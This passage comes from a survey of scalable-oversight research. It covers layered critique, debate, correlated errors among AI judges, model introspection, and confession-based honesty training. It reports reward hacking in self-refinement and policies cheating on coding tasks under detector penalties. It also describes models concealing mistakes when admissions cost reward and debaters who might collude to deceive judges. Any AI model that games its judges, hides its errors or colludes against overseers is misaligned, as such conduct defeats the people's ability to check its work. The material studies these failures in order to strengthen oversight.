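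Updating the reference does harm under the vote and helps under the outside judge, because it only determines how far training moves in the direction the score already favours. With a fixed reference, both loops stop after the first step, leaving the wrong answer at 0.64 under the vote and the right answer at 0.52 under the outside judge. A perfect judge would have brought the right answer to 0.59 with the same fixed reference. Noise therefore changes where training ends when a penalty ties the policy to its starting point, and "rate, not fate" holds only without that penalty.

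## Experiments that stack critiques without training

The theoretical results depend on assumptions about how judges err, and some of those assumptions can be tested without training a model. Experimenters give people or models questions with a hidden answer key, have them criticise one another's answers, and check whether each new layer of criticism gets closer to the correct answer. Because no model's parameters change, no policy can learn to exploit its judges over thousands of rounds, so the experiments measure what each layer adds before any model is trained against it.

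### People criticising people

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them full-time data annotators, and gave them multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. The questions were divided into five tasks of 64 each: English reading from the CET-6 (a university test), Chinese reading and mathematics from the Gaokao (the national university entrance examination), and two sets of reasoning problems from the civil service examination.

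People wrote everything in the critique-of-critique design described earlier, from the two original responses to the second-order critique. On two of the tasks, a third-order critic also read two second-order critiques and everything at the levels below. Annotators rotated among randomly assigned levels, had up to 20 minutes per question and could not look anything up.

Accuracy on Gaokao mathematics rose from 66.3% for single responses to 82.5% for critiques, 90.6% for second-order critiques and 93.8% for third-order ones. On CET-6 it rose from 49.1% to 58.1%, 60.9% and 67.2%. In all five tasks, accuracy was higher for critiques than for responses, and higher still for second-order critiques. The annotators also became more confident and took about the same time or less, although they had more to read.

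A critic has the help of two other people's answers, so doing better than a single answer proves little. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each level with a majority vote that took a similar amount of work. A second-order critique involves five pieces of work: two responses, two critiques and the final verdict. A vote among five responses, or among three critiques of the same two responses, takes about the same effort. The table shows the result of whichever vote did better.

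| Task | Single response | Second-order critique | Better vote at equal effort | Lead over the vote, in questions out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading (CET-6) | 49.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 0.1 |
| Gaokao mathematics | 66.3% | 90.6% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 71.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 0 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 1.0 |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7% | 85.9% | 84.9% | 0.7 |

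Most of the improvement over a single response therefore came from having more people work on the question. On mathematics, a vote among five responses already reached 81.8%. Arranging the work in layers added less than one correct answer per task on average. The third level did somewhat better on CET-6, beating the best vote by 2.5 questions, but on mathematics it led by less than two (93.75% against 91.15%). With samples this small, 60 correct answers out of 64 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 85% to 98%.

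Wen and colleagues also tested whether critics merely went along with the answers they had read. Their "naive vote" takes the most common answer among everything below the critic and breaks ties at random. On mathematics it scored 66.4% at the first level and 81.3% at the second, well below the critics. The first-level vote is a weak baseline, because with only two responses a random tie-break is no better than picking one of them. But the critics' lead over it does show that people could tell which of two conflicting answers was right. If the two mathematics responses had erred independently, both would have been right 44% of the time, both wrong 11% of the time, and split 45% of the time. A critic who always accepted two right answers and never recovered from two wrong ones would have had to choose correctly in about 86% of the splits to reach the critics' 82.5%. Since some questions are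 harder than others, splits were probably rarer than that. In that case, the critics must have chosen correctly even more often, unless they found the right answer for some of the pairs that were both wrong.

Every question in these experiments had one correct option, which the supervisor was not told. The experiments therefore don't show how well people would do on the council's traffic memo, where reviewers might share a false belief or disagree about what matters.

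### People judging models' critiques

The more relevant case for scalable oversight is a person judging models that are better than them at the task. Wen and colleagues gave the same annotators harder mathematics questions and reading questions from TEM-4, a test for English majors. The 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 wrote the responses, critiques and second-order critiques. An annotator read the chain up to a given level and gave the final answer.

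| Task and model | Person alone | Person reading AI responses | Person also reading AI critiques | Person also reading AI second-order critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The 72B model's own mathematics responses were right 63.3% of the time. A person who scored 43.8% alone scored 68.8% after reading them, higher than either the person or the model alone. This is good evidence that a weaker judge can correct a stronger model on questions with definite answers.

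It is less clear whether further layers help. The last level lowered accuracy in three of the four settings and raised it in the fourth. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 questions per setting again. If so, the drops were one, three and two questions and the rise was five, too few to establish either a limit on useful depth or a benefit from more of it. By that level the person was also adding little to the models' own work. The person's verdict was more accurate than the AI second-order critiques by 3.9, 1.6 and 3.9 points in three settings and less accurate by 0.8 in the other.

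The choice of questions probably made the results look better. Wen and colleagues removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong, because uniform outputs give critics nothing to compare. But supervision is needed most on questions that a model always gets wrong. Every response in the chain would be mistaken, and the person would have to find the right answer alone.

### Models judging models

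When models did all the work, the gains mostly disappeared. Wen and colleagues tested the protocol with a range of models on five benchmarks, including competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). In most cases, critiques did not reliably improve on the models' first responses at any level.

They then looked only at hard questions, defined as those a model answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time in ten rounds of sampling. The first critique helped on these questions, raising Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 31.7% to 34.6% on MATH and from 25.7% to 39.6% on TruthfulQA. Higher-order critiques added almost nothing. Across Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 2 9B (a small Google model) on the three benchmarks, accuracy with the third-order critique ranged from 2.7 points lower to 1.3 points higher than with the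 first.

Selecting hard questions in this way can also exaggerate the gain from critique. A question that a model usually gets right will sometimes fall below the cut-off by chance, and new attempts at it will then look like an improvement. If the same samples were used both to select the questions and to calculate response accuracy, as the description suggests, some of the gain is regression to the mean.

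Critique's one clear advantage over voting was on questions that a model usually gets wrong, where a vote tends to select the popular mistake. On the hard TruthfulQA questions, Gemma's single responses were right 24.7% of the time, its majority votes 22.6%, and its critiques 40.0%. Reading the arguments for two answers moved the model away from its usual mistakes.

Splitting the results by what each critic had read shows why the higher levels failed. Each figure is the share of cases in which the critic ended with the right answer. At the second and third levels, the two inputs are critiques whose conclusions may be right or wrong.

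| Inputs | Gemma 2 9B: first, second and third level | Qwen2.5-14B: first, second and third level |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3%, 89.8%, 92.8% | 98.4%, 97.1%, 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3%, 46.5%, 51.1% | 55.5%, 55.7%, 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 13.6%, 4.8%, 2.7% | 1.1%, 1.6%, 1.3% |

When Qwen's critic read two wrong answers, it gave the right one only 1.1% of the time. When the two answers disagreed, it was right slightly more than half the time. A critic that always adopted a shared answer and otherwise picked one of the two at random would, on average, be exactly as accurate as the responses it read. All of Qwen's gain therefore has to come from its small edge when the answers disagreed. This explanation fits the MATH result quite well. If two responses are each right 31.7% of the time and err independently, the rates in the table predict a critic accuracy of 34.4%, and the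 measured accuracy was 34.6%.

Gemma's critic initially deferred less than Qwen's. It corrected 13.6% of the pairs in which both members were wrong, but it also introduced an error in more than a third of the pairs in which both were right. Higher up the chain it did both less often, until it behaved much like Qwen's. By the third level, the critic was almost certain to miss an error that had already been missed twice.

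These are small models from 2024, and current ones may be better at choosing between conflicting answers. The calculation is still a simple way to test them. A second layer needs to do well on split pairs to be useful at all, and it also needs to correct some pairs in which both answers are wrong to fix mistakes that the layer below agrees on.

### Critics that reject correct work

Gemma found faults that do not exist in correct pairs. In self-correction, where a model reviews and revises its own answer, this kind of error can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Wen and colleagues link their results to earlier doubts about self-correction, including those in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023).

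Later work suggests that the problem depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Gupta and Joshi summarise results from *Variation in Verification* (2026) on models that check answers without a reference solution. The checker rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter. When a stronger model wrote the answers, the share of wrong answers the checker rejected fell from 68% to 17%, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes look more like good work.

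The checker rejects 17% of wrong answers and accepts the other 83%. J is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, so it is positive only if the checker accepts more than 83% of correct answers. If the 49.0% rejection rate for correct answers applied to the same set, J would be about −0.32, and the checker would accept wrong answers more often than correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report the two rates separately, so this combination is hypothetical, but it shows how a checker that works on easy problems could mislead on the difficult ones where people most want help.

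An audit of coding tasks by Rajan (2026), also in Gupta and Joshi's survey, found a similar problem with adding a layer of checks. The tasks' existing tests let some faulty programs through, so language models wrote more tests to catch them. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference solution. A repair loop that accepted changes only after running the code in a container did better, fixing 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. Running the code provides information that did not come from the model writing the tests, which may also explain why self-refinement has worked better in programming than in other kinds of reasoning.

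### Rewriting an essay for a judge

An essay can't be checked by running it, as a program can. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when one model both writes and grades essays. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it compared the model's scores with human ratings at every step.

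The experiment began with 23 human-written college application essays. A model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. The same model, acting as author, then rewrote the essay. It went through this cycle five times. Three people with a humanities background then rated each version using the same rubric. No rater saw two versions of the same essay, so none could tell which was supposed to be the improved one.

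GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over successive rewrites, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human ones and then levelled off, while the human ratings fell at the last rewrite. That last step is an example of drift without training. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap between model and human scores was smaller, and the human ratings were rising towards the end.

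To find the cause, Pan and colleagues had the same model, GPT-3.5, grade each essay without the earlier conversation. These scores stayed close to the human ratings, so the model could grade the rewritten essays reasonably well. Something about the exchange between author and judge had distorted its original scores.

The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. When the author and the judge saw the same number, the gap between model and human scores was obvious, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the author and the judge to misread the rubric in the same way. This is still a hypothesis, and 23 starting essays are a small sample for a subjective task.

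The result has a practical use because running a fresh copy of the judge takes little compute. It also suggests that copies of one model don't always make the same mistakes. Some errors come from what the model learned in training and will appear in every copy, but others come from the conversation, and a copy that has not read it may avoid them.

### Debate

Recursive critique and self-refinement don't require disagreement, so if two critics make the same mistake, the next layer receives critiques that agree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method that builds in disagreement. Two models defend opposing answers, and a judge who may know much less than either of them picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, so each model gains by exposing errors in the other's case.

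Suppose one model claims that the road charge would raise 40 million a year, and its opponent replies that the estimate counts weekend traffic twice. The first model then has to defend that row of the table, and the judge can settle the dispute by checking one row instead of a long memo.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single model's proof, because correct answers to these problems come with short proofs. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class, by refereeing a debate between two perfect players. PSPACE includes questions such as "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move...". There can be too many replies for the judge to list, so the judge relies on the opponent to choose one. The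 result assumes that both players argue optimally, however much computation that takes.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated-arguments problem, which can arise without this assumption. A dishonest debater can build a long argument whose flaw neither side can locate. If an argument has 100 independent steps that each look 99% certain, the chance that all hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but cannot say which step fails, and whichever step it challenges will probably survive. The judge cannot simply reject all such arguments, because an honest argument about a difficult subject may also be long and hard to check.

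Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover model breaks its claim into smaller claims. An estimator model gives a probability for each, without having to find the false one. The prover must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the 100-step example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99% and the conclusion 37%. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it has no good way to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

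The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion. The 100-step chain fails this condition because raising each estimate from 99% to 99.9% would raise the conclusion from 37% to about 90%. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on such small differences, for example one that uses several separate lines of evidence. Some true claims may have no stable argument, and the theorem doesn't help with those.

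Debate experiments have had mixed results. According to Wen and colleagues, studies with human and model debaters in 2023 and 2024 were promising on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long texts, but Kenton and colleagues (2024) found limited benefits on a broader set of reasoning tasks. Debate may be most useful when the debaters have information that the judge lacks and can quote it as evidence.

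Engels and colleagues tested many combinations of judge and debater. On TruthfulQA, judges won more often as their general ability increased, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and a logic benchmark, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, greater ability helped neither side much. In a game about sabotaged code, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced sabotage that worked.

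The TruthfulQA result gives some support to the idea that a weaker judge can withstand persuasive models. But a more capable judge would also answer more of these questions correctly without a debate, so the improvement with judge ability doesn't show how much the debate contributed. Engels and colleagues also point out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

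In these experiments, one debater defends the correct answer and the other defends a wrong one, which corresponds to the "one right, one wrong" row in the breakdown of Wen and colleagues' critics. In real use, both debaters might defend wrong answers, such as two bad traffic forecasts that rest on the same mistaken assumption. Either debater could expose that mistake only if it noticed it.

### How often models make the same mistakes

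Critique and debate both depend on whether one model can see what another has missed. The simplest measure of this is how often two models give the same wrong answer, but highly accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

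κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the probability that two independent models of the same accuracy would pick the same option if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

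For example, if two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. Suppose both are right on 72% of questions and both wrong on 12%. If they choose the same wrong option on 9% of questions and different ones on 3%, observed agreement is 0.81 and κ is about 0.45. If their wrong options always differ, agreement is 0.72 and κ is about 0.19. An older measure, error consistency, uses only whether each model is right or wrong, so it gives 0.5 in both cases. The distinction matters for supervision because the next layer can at least see a disagreement when the wrong answers differ.

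Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judge models marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the answer key. The researchers calculated similarity and accuracy separately from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since models that resemble a good judge tend to be accurate. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

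In one case, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Earlier studies had found that judges tend to favour their own outputs, which is called self-preference, and some public rankings respond by excluding the judge from the models they rank. The new results suggest that this isn't enough, because models from the same family and other similar models still benefit.

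A judge can favour related models without recognising them. If it marks answers by comparing them with the ones it would have given, a model that makes the same error as the judge gets a higher mark than one that makes a different error, or even one that is correct. For the council's memo, a critic may approve a forecast simply because it would have made the same one.

Models' errors may become more correlated as the models become more capable. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same accuracy range. The more accurate groups had a higher average κ, and question difficulty explained little of the increase. This evidence is correlational and limited to multiple-choice tests, but two studies from 2026 also found strongly correlated errors in newer judges.

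*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tests nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. On 1,000 items, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes by the formula given earlier. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one, on average. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time.

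The panel reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for its best single member and about 94% for a simulated panel whose judges had the same individual error rates but made independent mistakes. On two related datasets and on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. However, identifying the best judge requires an answer key.

Several remedies did little to help. Rewording the prompt or reordering the labels left the number of effective votes almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Better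 weighting may still help in some cases, because Gupta and Joshi cite a method that models the causes of shared errors and beat majority voting on most benchmarks.

The effect remains on items where at least 80% of the 100 people agreed, and on those items the panel was worth 2.67 votes. This check matters because many of the items are arguably ambiguous, and disagreeing with the majority isn't always a mistake. The models also shared a bias toward seeing contradictions too often. Contradictions made up 16.5% of the correct labels, but 51% of the confusions on items that all nine models got wrong came from calling something a contradiction.

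*Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested three newer judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on RewardBench, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes carried only as much information as 1.41 independent votes. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the correlations among frontier judges.

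Errors in the answer key could explain part of this. When the key is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. Suppose two judges choose between two answers, each with a true error rate of 5%, and their mistakes are independent. If 3% of the labels are wrong, each judge will appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.33. In the study's main panel of ten weaker judges, flipping up to 10% of the labels barely affected the result. But those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so their own mistakes would have hidden the effect, which matters even with a few bad labels when judges are as accurate as the newer three.

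Mixing strong and weak judges produces more independent votes. The errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83 on RewardBench. But the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate there than that of the three newest judges alone (91.5% against 93.3%). On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safe and helpful answers, those three judges were individually right only 71% of the time, and the mixed panel beat them by 71.3% to 68.0%. Weaker judges seem to be worth adding when the strong ones are not much better at the task.

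These correlations also reduce the benefit of layering judges. In the earlier example, adding a second independent judge with a veto cut the share of wrong replies accepted from 30% to 9% and raised J from 0.60 to 0.72. If the two judges' mistakes instead have a correlation of 0.56 on both wrong and correct replies, the pair accepts about 21% of wrong replies, and J rises only to 0.65. A chain of critiques may do even worse, because a critic reads the earlier verdict and may simply adopt it, as Qwen's did, whereas the members of these panels voted without seeing one another's answers.

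## Experiments on whether a model's introspection can serve as a check

The critics and judges in those experiments worked from text alone, and many of them missed the same errors. A model that reports on its own answer may have more information, because producing the answer involved calculations that never appear in the text. If the model can report some of those calculations accurately, asking it about its own work would add a check that takes little compute.

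Researchers use the word "introspection" for several kinds of report. If the model that wrote the council's memo says it is 70% sure of its traffic forecast, it is stating its confidence. If it says the forecast came from remembered figures for another city, it is reporting an internal state. If it says it made up a citation against instructions, it is admitting that it broke an instruction.

Each kind of report has to meet a different condition to count as evidence independent of the answer. Stated confidence must help separate right answers from wrong ones better than the question and answer alone. Good calibration, where for example 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct, is not enough. A model that is right on 80% of questions and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers.

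*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out criteria for a model's reports about its internal states that suit a supervisor's purpose. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. This influence must also be internal. A model that reads its own strange sentence and concludes that something went wrong does not meet this criterion, because any outside reader could do the same. Finally, the model must have registered the state before putting it into words, though Lindsey's experiments test this only indirectly.

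An admission is informative if it is much more likely after a violation than after compliance. It is also more trustworthy if the model loses nothing by making it. When the violation is visible in the text, an admission mainly saves the supervisor the work of looking for it.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has information about itself that another model cannot learn from examples. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to answer questions about its own replies, such as what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first. Both models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

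On tasks held back from training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o likewise predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did (49.4% against 36.6%). More examples did not close the gap. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. Its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), although this training included no questions about its own behaviour.

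The self-trained models also learned something about probabilities, although their training examples gave only the most likely answer. On one task, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it was trained on its own behaviour, while the error for another model trained on Llama's behaviour was 21.3.

A model can predict its own answers accurately without being able to predict whether they are correct. For example, a model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle can predict that answer perfectly. Binder and colleagues point out that the properties in their experiment are simple functions of the model's own answer, whereas correctness depends on facts the model can't access directly. A more relevant test for supervision is whether a model predicts its own chance of being right better than another model can. Binder and colleagues cite one earlier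 study that tested this with GPT-3-level models, and describe its results as mixed but generally positive.

The advantage models had in predicting their own behavior also disappeared on a task closer to supervision. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was 76.5% accurate. Models also failed to predict properties of their long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by simulating its reply internally, which would work for a word or two but not for a review or a council memo.

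*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another objection. If two models have different training data or learn in different ways, those differences may explain why one predicts itself better. Testing each pair in both directions rules out the possibility that one model is simply the better predictor, but each model may still find its own habits easier to learn.

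### Planting a thought and asking about it

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025) describes a more direct approach by Lindsey. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations that a word such as "dust" produced and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern representing the concept. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

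Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best strength and depth in the network. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without an injection, the production models made no false reports in 100 trials. Injecting the same patterns did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general push towards agreement does not explain the result. Lindsey still calls the ability highly unreliable.

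In another experiment, which is closer to an admission of error, Lindsey placed an irrelevant word, such as "bread", in the model's reply and then asked about it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its intention therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, which an outside critic reading the text could not have used. However, the account only concerns whether the output matched the intention, so a model that intended to write a mistaken forecast would truthfully say that it meant to.

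In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. The detection rate depended on where in the network they injected the concept, reaching 53.9% for Qwen3-235B and 31.7% for Llama 3.1 405B. The models identified the right concept at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time, respectively. When Qwen gave a wrong concept, it was "apple" in 74.8% of cases, whatever the researchers had injected. The models seemed to detect something unusual without identifying it, and then fill in a common word.

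Some of the detections were also unreliable. At many depths, the models said "yes" about as often when asked about injections into a different model as when asked about injections into themselves. Even at a depth where this bias was low, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials at one injection strength. Qwen still reported injections into itself more often than it made any of these false claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a real effect remains.

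In these experiments, the injection continued while the model wrote its reply, so the added pattern could push the concept's name into the text. *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids this by ending the injection before the model answers, and finds that its main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, can still detect the injection. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3-235B named the concept correctly much less often when they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, which again suggests that detecting an injection and identifying it are separate abilities.

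The models may be responding to anything irregular, rather than specifically to changes in their internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, they could not distinguish it from injection.

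Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. One such label measured how strongly a model held to a remembered fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. A simple classifier that saw only representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted one version of the label for Gemma 3 27B with 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for Gemma itself. Success on such a task therefore doesn't require access to internal states.

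An alarm that responds to any kind of irregularity might still be useful to a supervisor. But a widespread misconception, or a familiar method applied to the wrong problem, may not trigger it, because the model may process such an error the same way it processes a correct belief.

### What a model can put into words

A model seems able to report only part of what it represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* locates this part in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the activations that, on average over many contexts, makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. The researchers then split each concept's activation pattern into a part built from up to 16 of these directions and a remainder.

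The reportable part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. To test its effect, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the reportable part with that of another item, the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. This happened in 5% of trials when they replaced the rest of the pattern instead, and the effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the reportable part.

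A model can also use information without putting it in a form it can report. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to continue a passage, it used the correct tense, but "past" did not appear among the lens's top readings. "Past" did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. The wording of a question thus affects which information the model can report, so a model may give no warning because it was not asked the right question.

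Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared what a model's activations contain with what the model reports. They altered OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Early in training, a simple classifier reading the activations identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of the base model's training, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%, but the model scored only 37.7% when the researchers altered the activations at a different depth.

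A high score on this task does not show that a model can inspect its reasoning in general. The classifier reached 37.2% even in a network with random weights, so the alteration leaves a trace that is easy to find. Rubin and colleagues add that finding the trace with a classifier does not prove that the model uses it to answer.

### Rewarding the report

If a model's report on its own answer affects the reward for that answer, training can teach the model to hide mistakes. Suppose a judge awards one point for a good memo but takes it away if the model admits to inventing a citation. The model then loses a point by admitting to an invention the judge would have missed.

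OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) tries to remove this incentive. After the model gives its main answer, the researchers ask it for a confession, a separate account of whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. The confession is rewarded only for honesty and does not affect the main answer's reward. The researchers trained GPT-5-Thinking this way and tested it on made-up facts, instruction following, scheming and exploiting faulty rewards. When the model hid a shortcoming in its main answer, it often disclosed it in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

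The method still needs a judge to decide whether a confession is honest. Suppose a judge working alone finds an invented citation 30% of the time, and so accepts a false denial 70% of the time. If the writer confesses and identifies the citation, the judge can look it up and might confirm the confession 95% of the time, so confessing earns more reward than denying. But if the writer neglected the effects on commuters, the judge might confirm a confession only half the time while still accepting 70% of false denials, so denying earns more. The researchers acknowledge that their method depends on disclosure being the easiest way to earn the reward, and their evidence for this is strongest for egregious misbehaviour.

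Stated confidence has a similar weakness. Let q be the probability that the policy states, and let p be its true chance of being right. A common penalty is the squared distance between q and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p, so the policy does best by stating its true chance. Without an answer key, however, a judge has to supply the outcome, and the best q becomes the probability that the judge accepts the answer. If the judge accepts 90% of memos and only 60% are sound, the policy learns to state 90%. This is different from a self-generated reward based on confidence.

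*HACKTRACE* (2026) tested self-reports under direct pressure by training a policy on programming tasks and reducing its reward when a detector flagged its solution as cheating. One detector relied on self-report and another had learned from observed behaviour. In one set of runs, the self-report detector gave cheating solutions an average score of 0.69 and honest ones 0.06, so it could still distinguish them under the penalty. In another set, it gave honest solutions 0.30, rising to 0.37 with further training, while the behaviour-based detector stayed near 0.01. The policy cheated only about 1% of the time under either penalty. The self-report penalty therefore did not lead to widespread concealed cheating, but it increasingly penalised honest solutions.

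Ordinary training can also suppress accurate reports. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse certain requests. They removed the pattern associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B's activations and repeated the injection test. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. J, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, therefore rose from 0.11 to 0.57. If half of all trials contain an injection, the chance that one was present despite a "no" is 47% for the original model and 28% for the modified one.

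Training on preferences also seems to help create the ability. Macar and colleagues found that neither the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B nor the version trained to imitate good replies could tell injections from ordinary trials. The ability appeared after DPO, the training on pairs of replies described earlier. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that a model's reports will stay as reliable when the developer changes the training method, even if the new training includes nothing about introspection.

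Training a model to report on itself can also change the behaviour it reports. In the Jacobian lens work, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved without interruptions, and removing the representations it had learned in this training largely reversed the improvement. This is a promising way to influence behaviour, but it also means that the report and the behaviour draw on the same representations, so an error in them could affect both.

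### An honest report under a vague rubric

Suppose the council's rubric says that a memo's traffic forecast must be "adequately supported", by which the council means supported by evidence from a city that has tried a similar charge. The model takes the phrase to mean that the forecast must cite at least one source. Of 100 memos, 60 cite such evidence, 30 cite an irrelevant source and 10 cite nothing.

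Even a perfectly honest model will admit failure on only the 10 memos without a source. It will report success on the other 90, although 30 of them do not give the council what it wanted, so its admissions cover a quarter of the 40 failures. The model may also be 95% confident that each of the 90 memos meets the requirement, and it would be well calibrated by its own reading of the rubric. Asking more copies of the model will not help if they read the phrase the same way.

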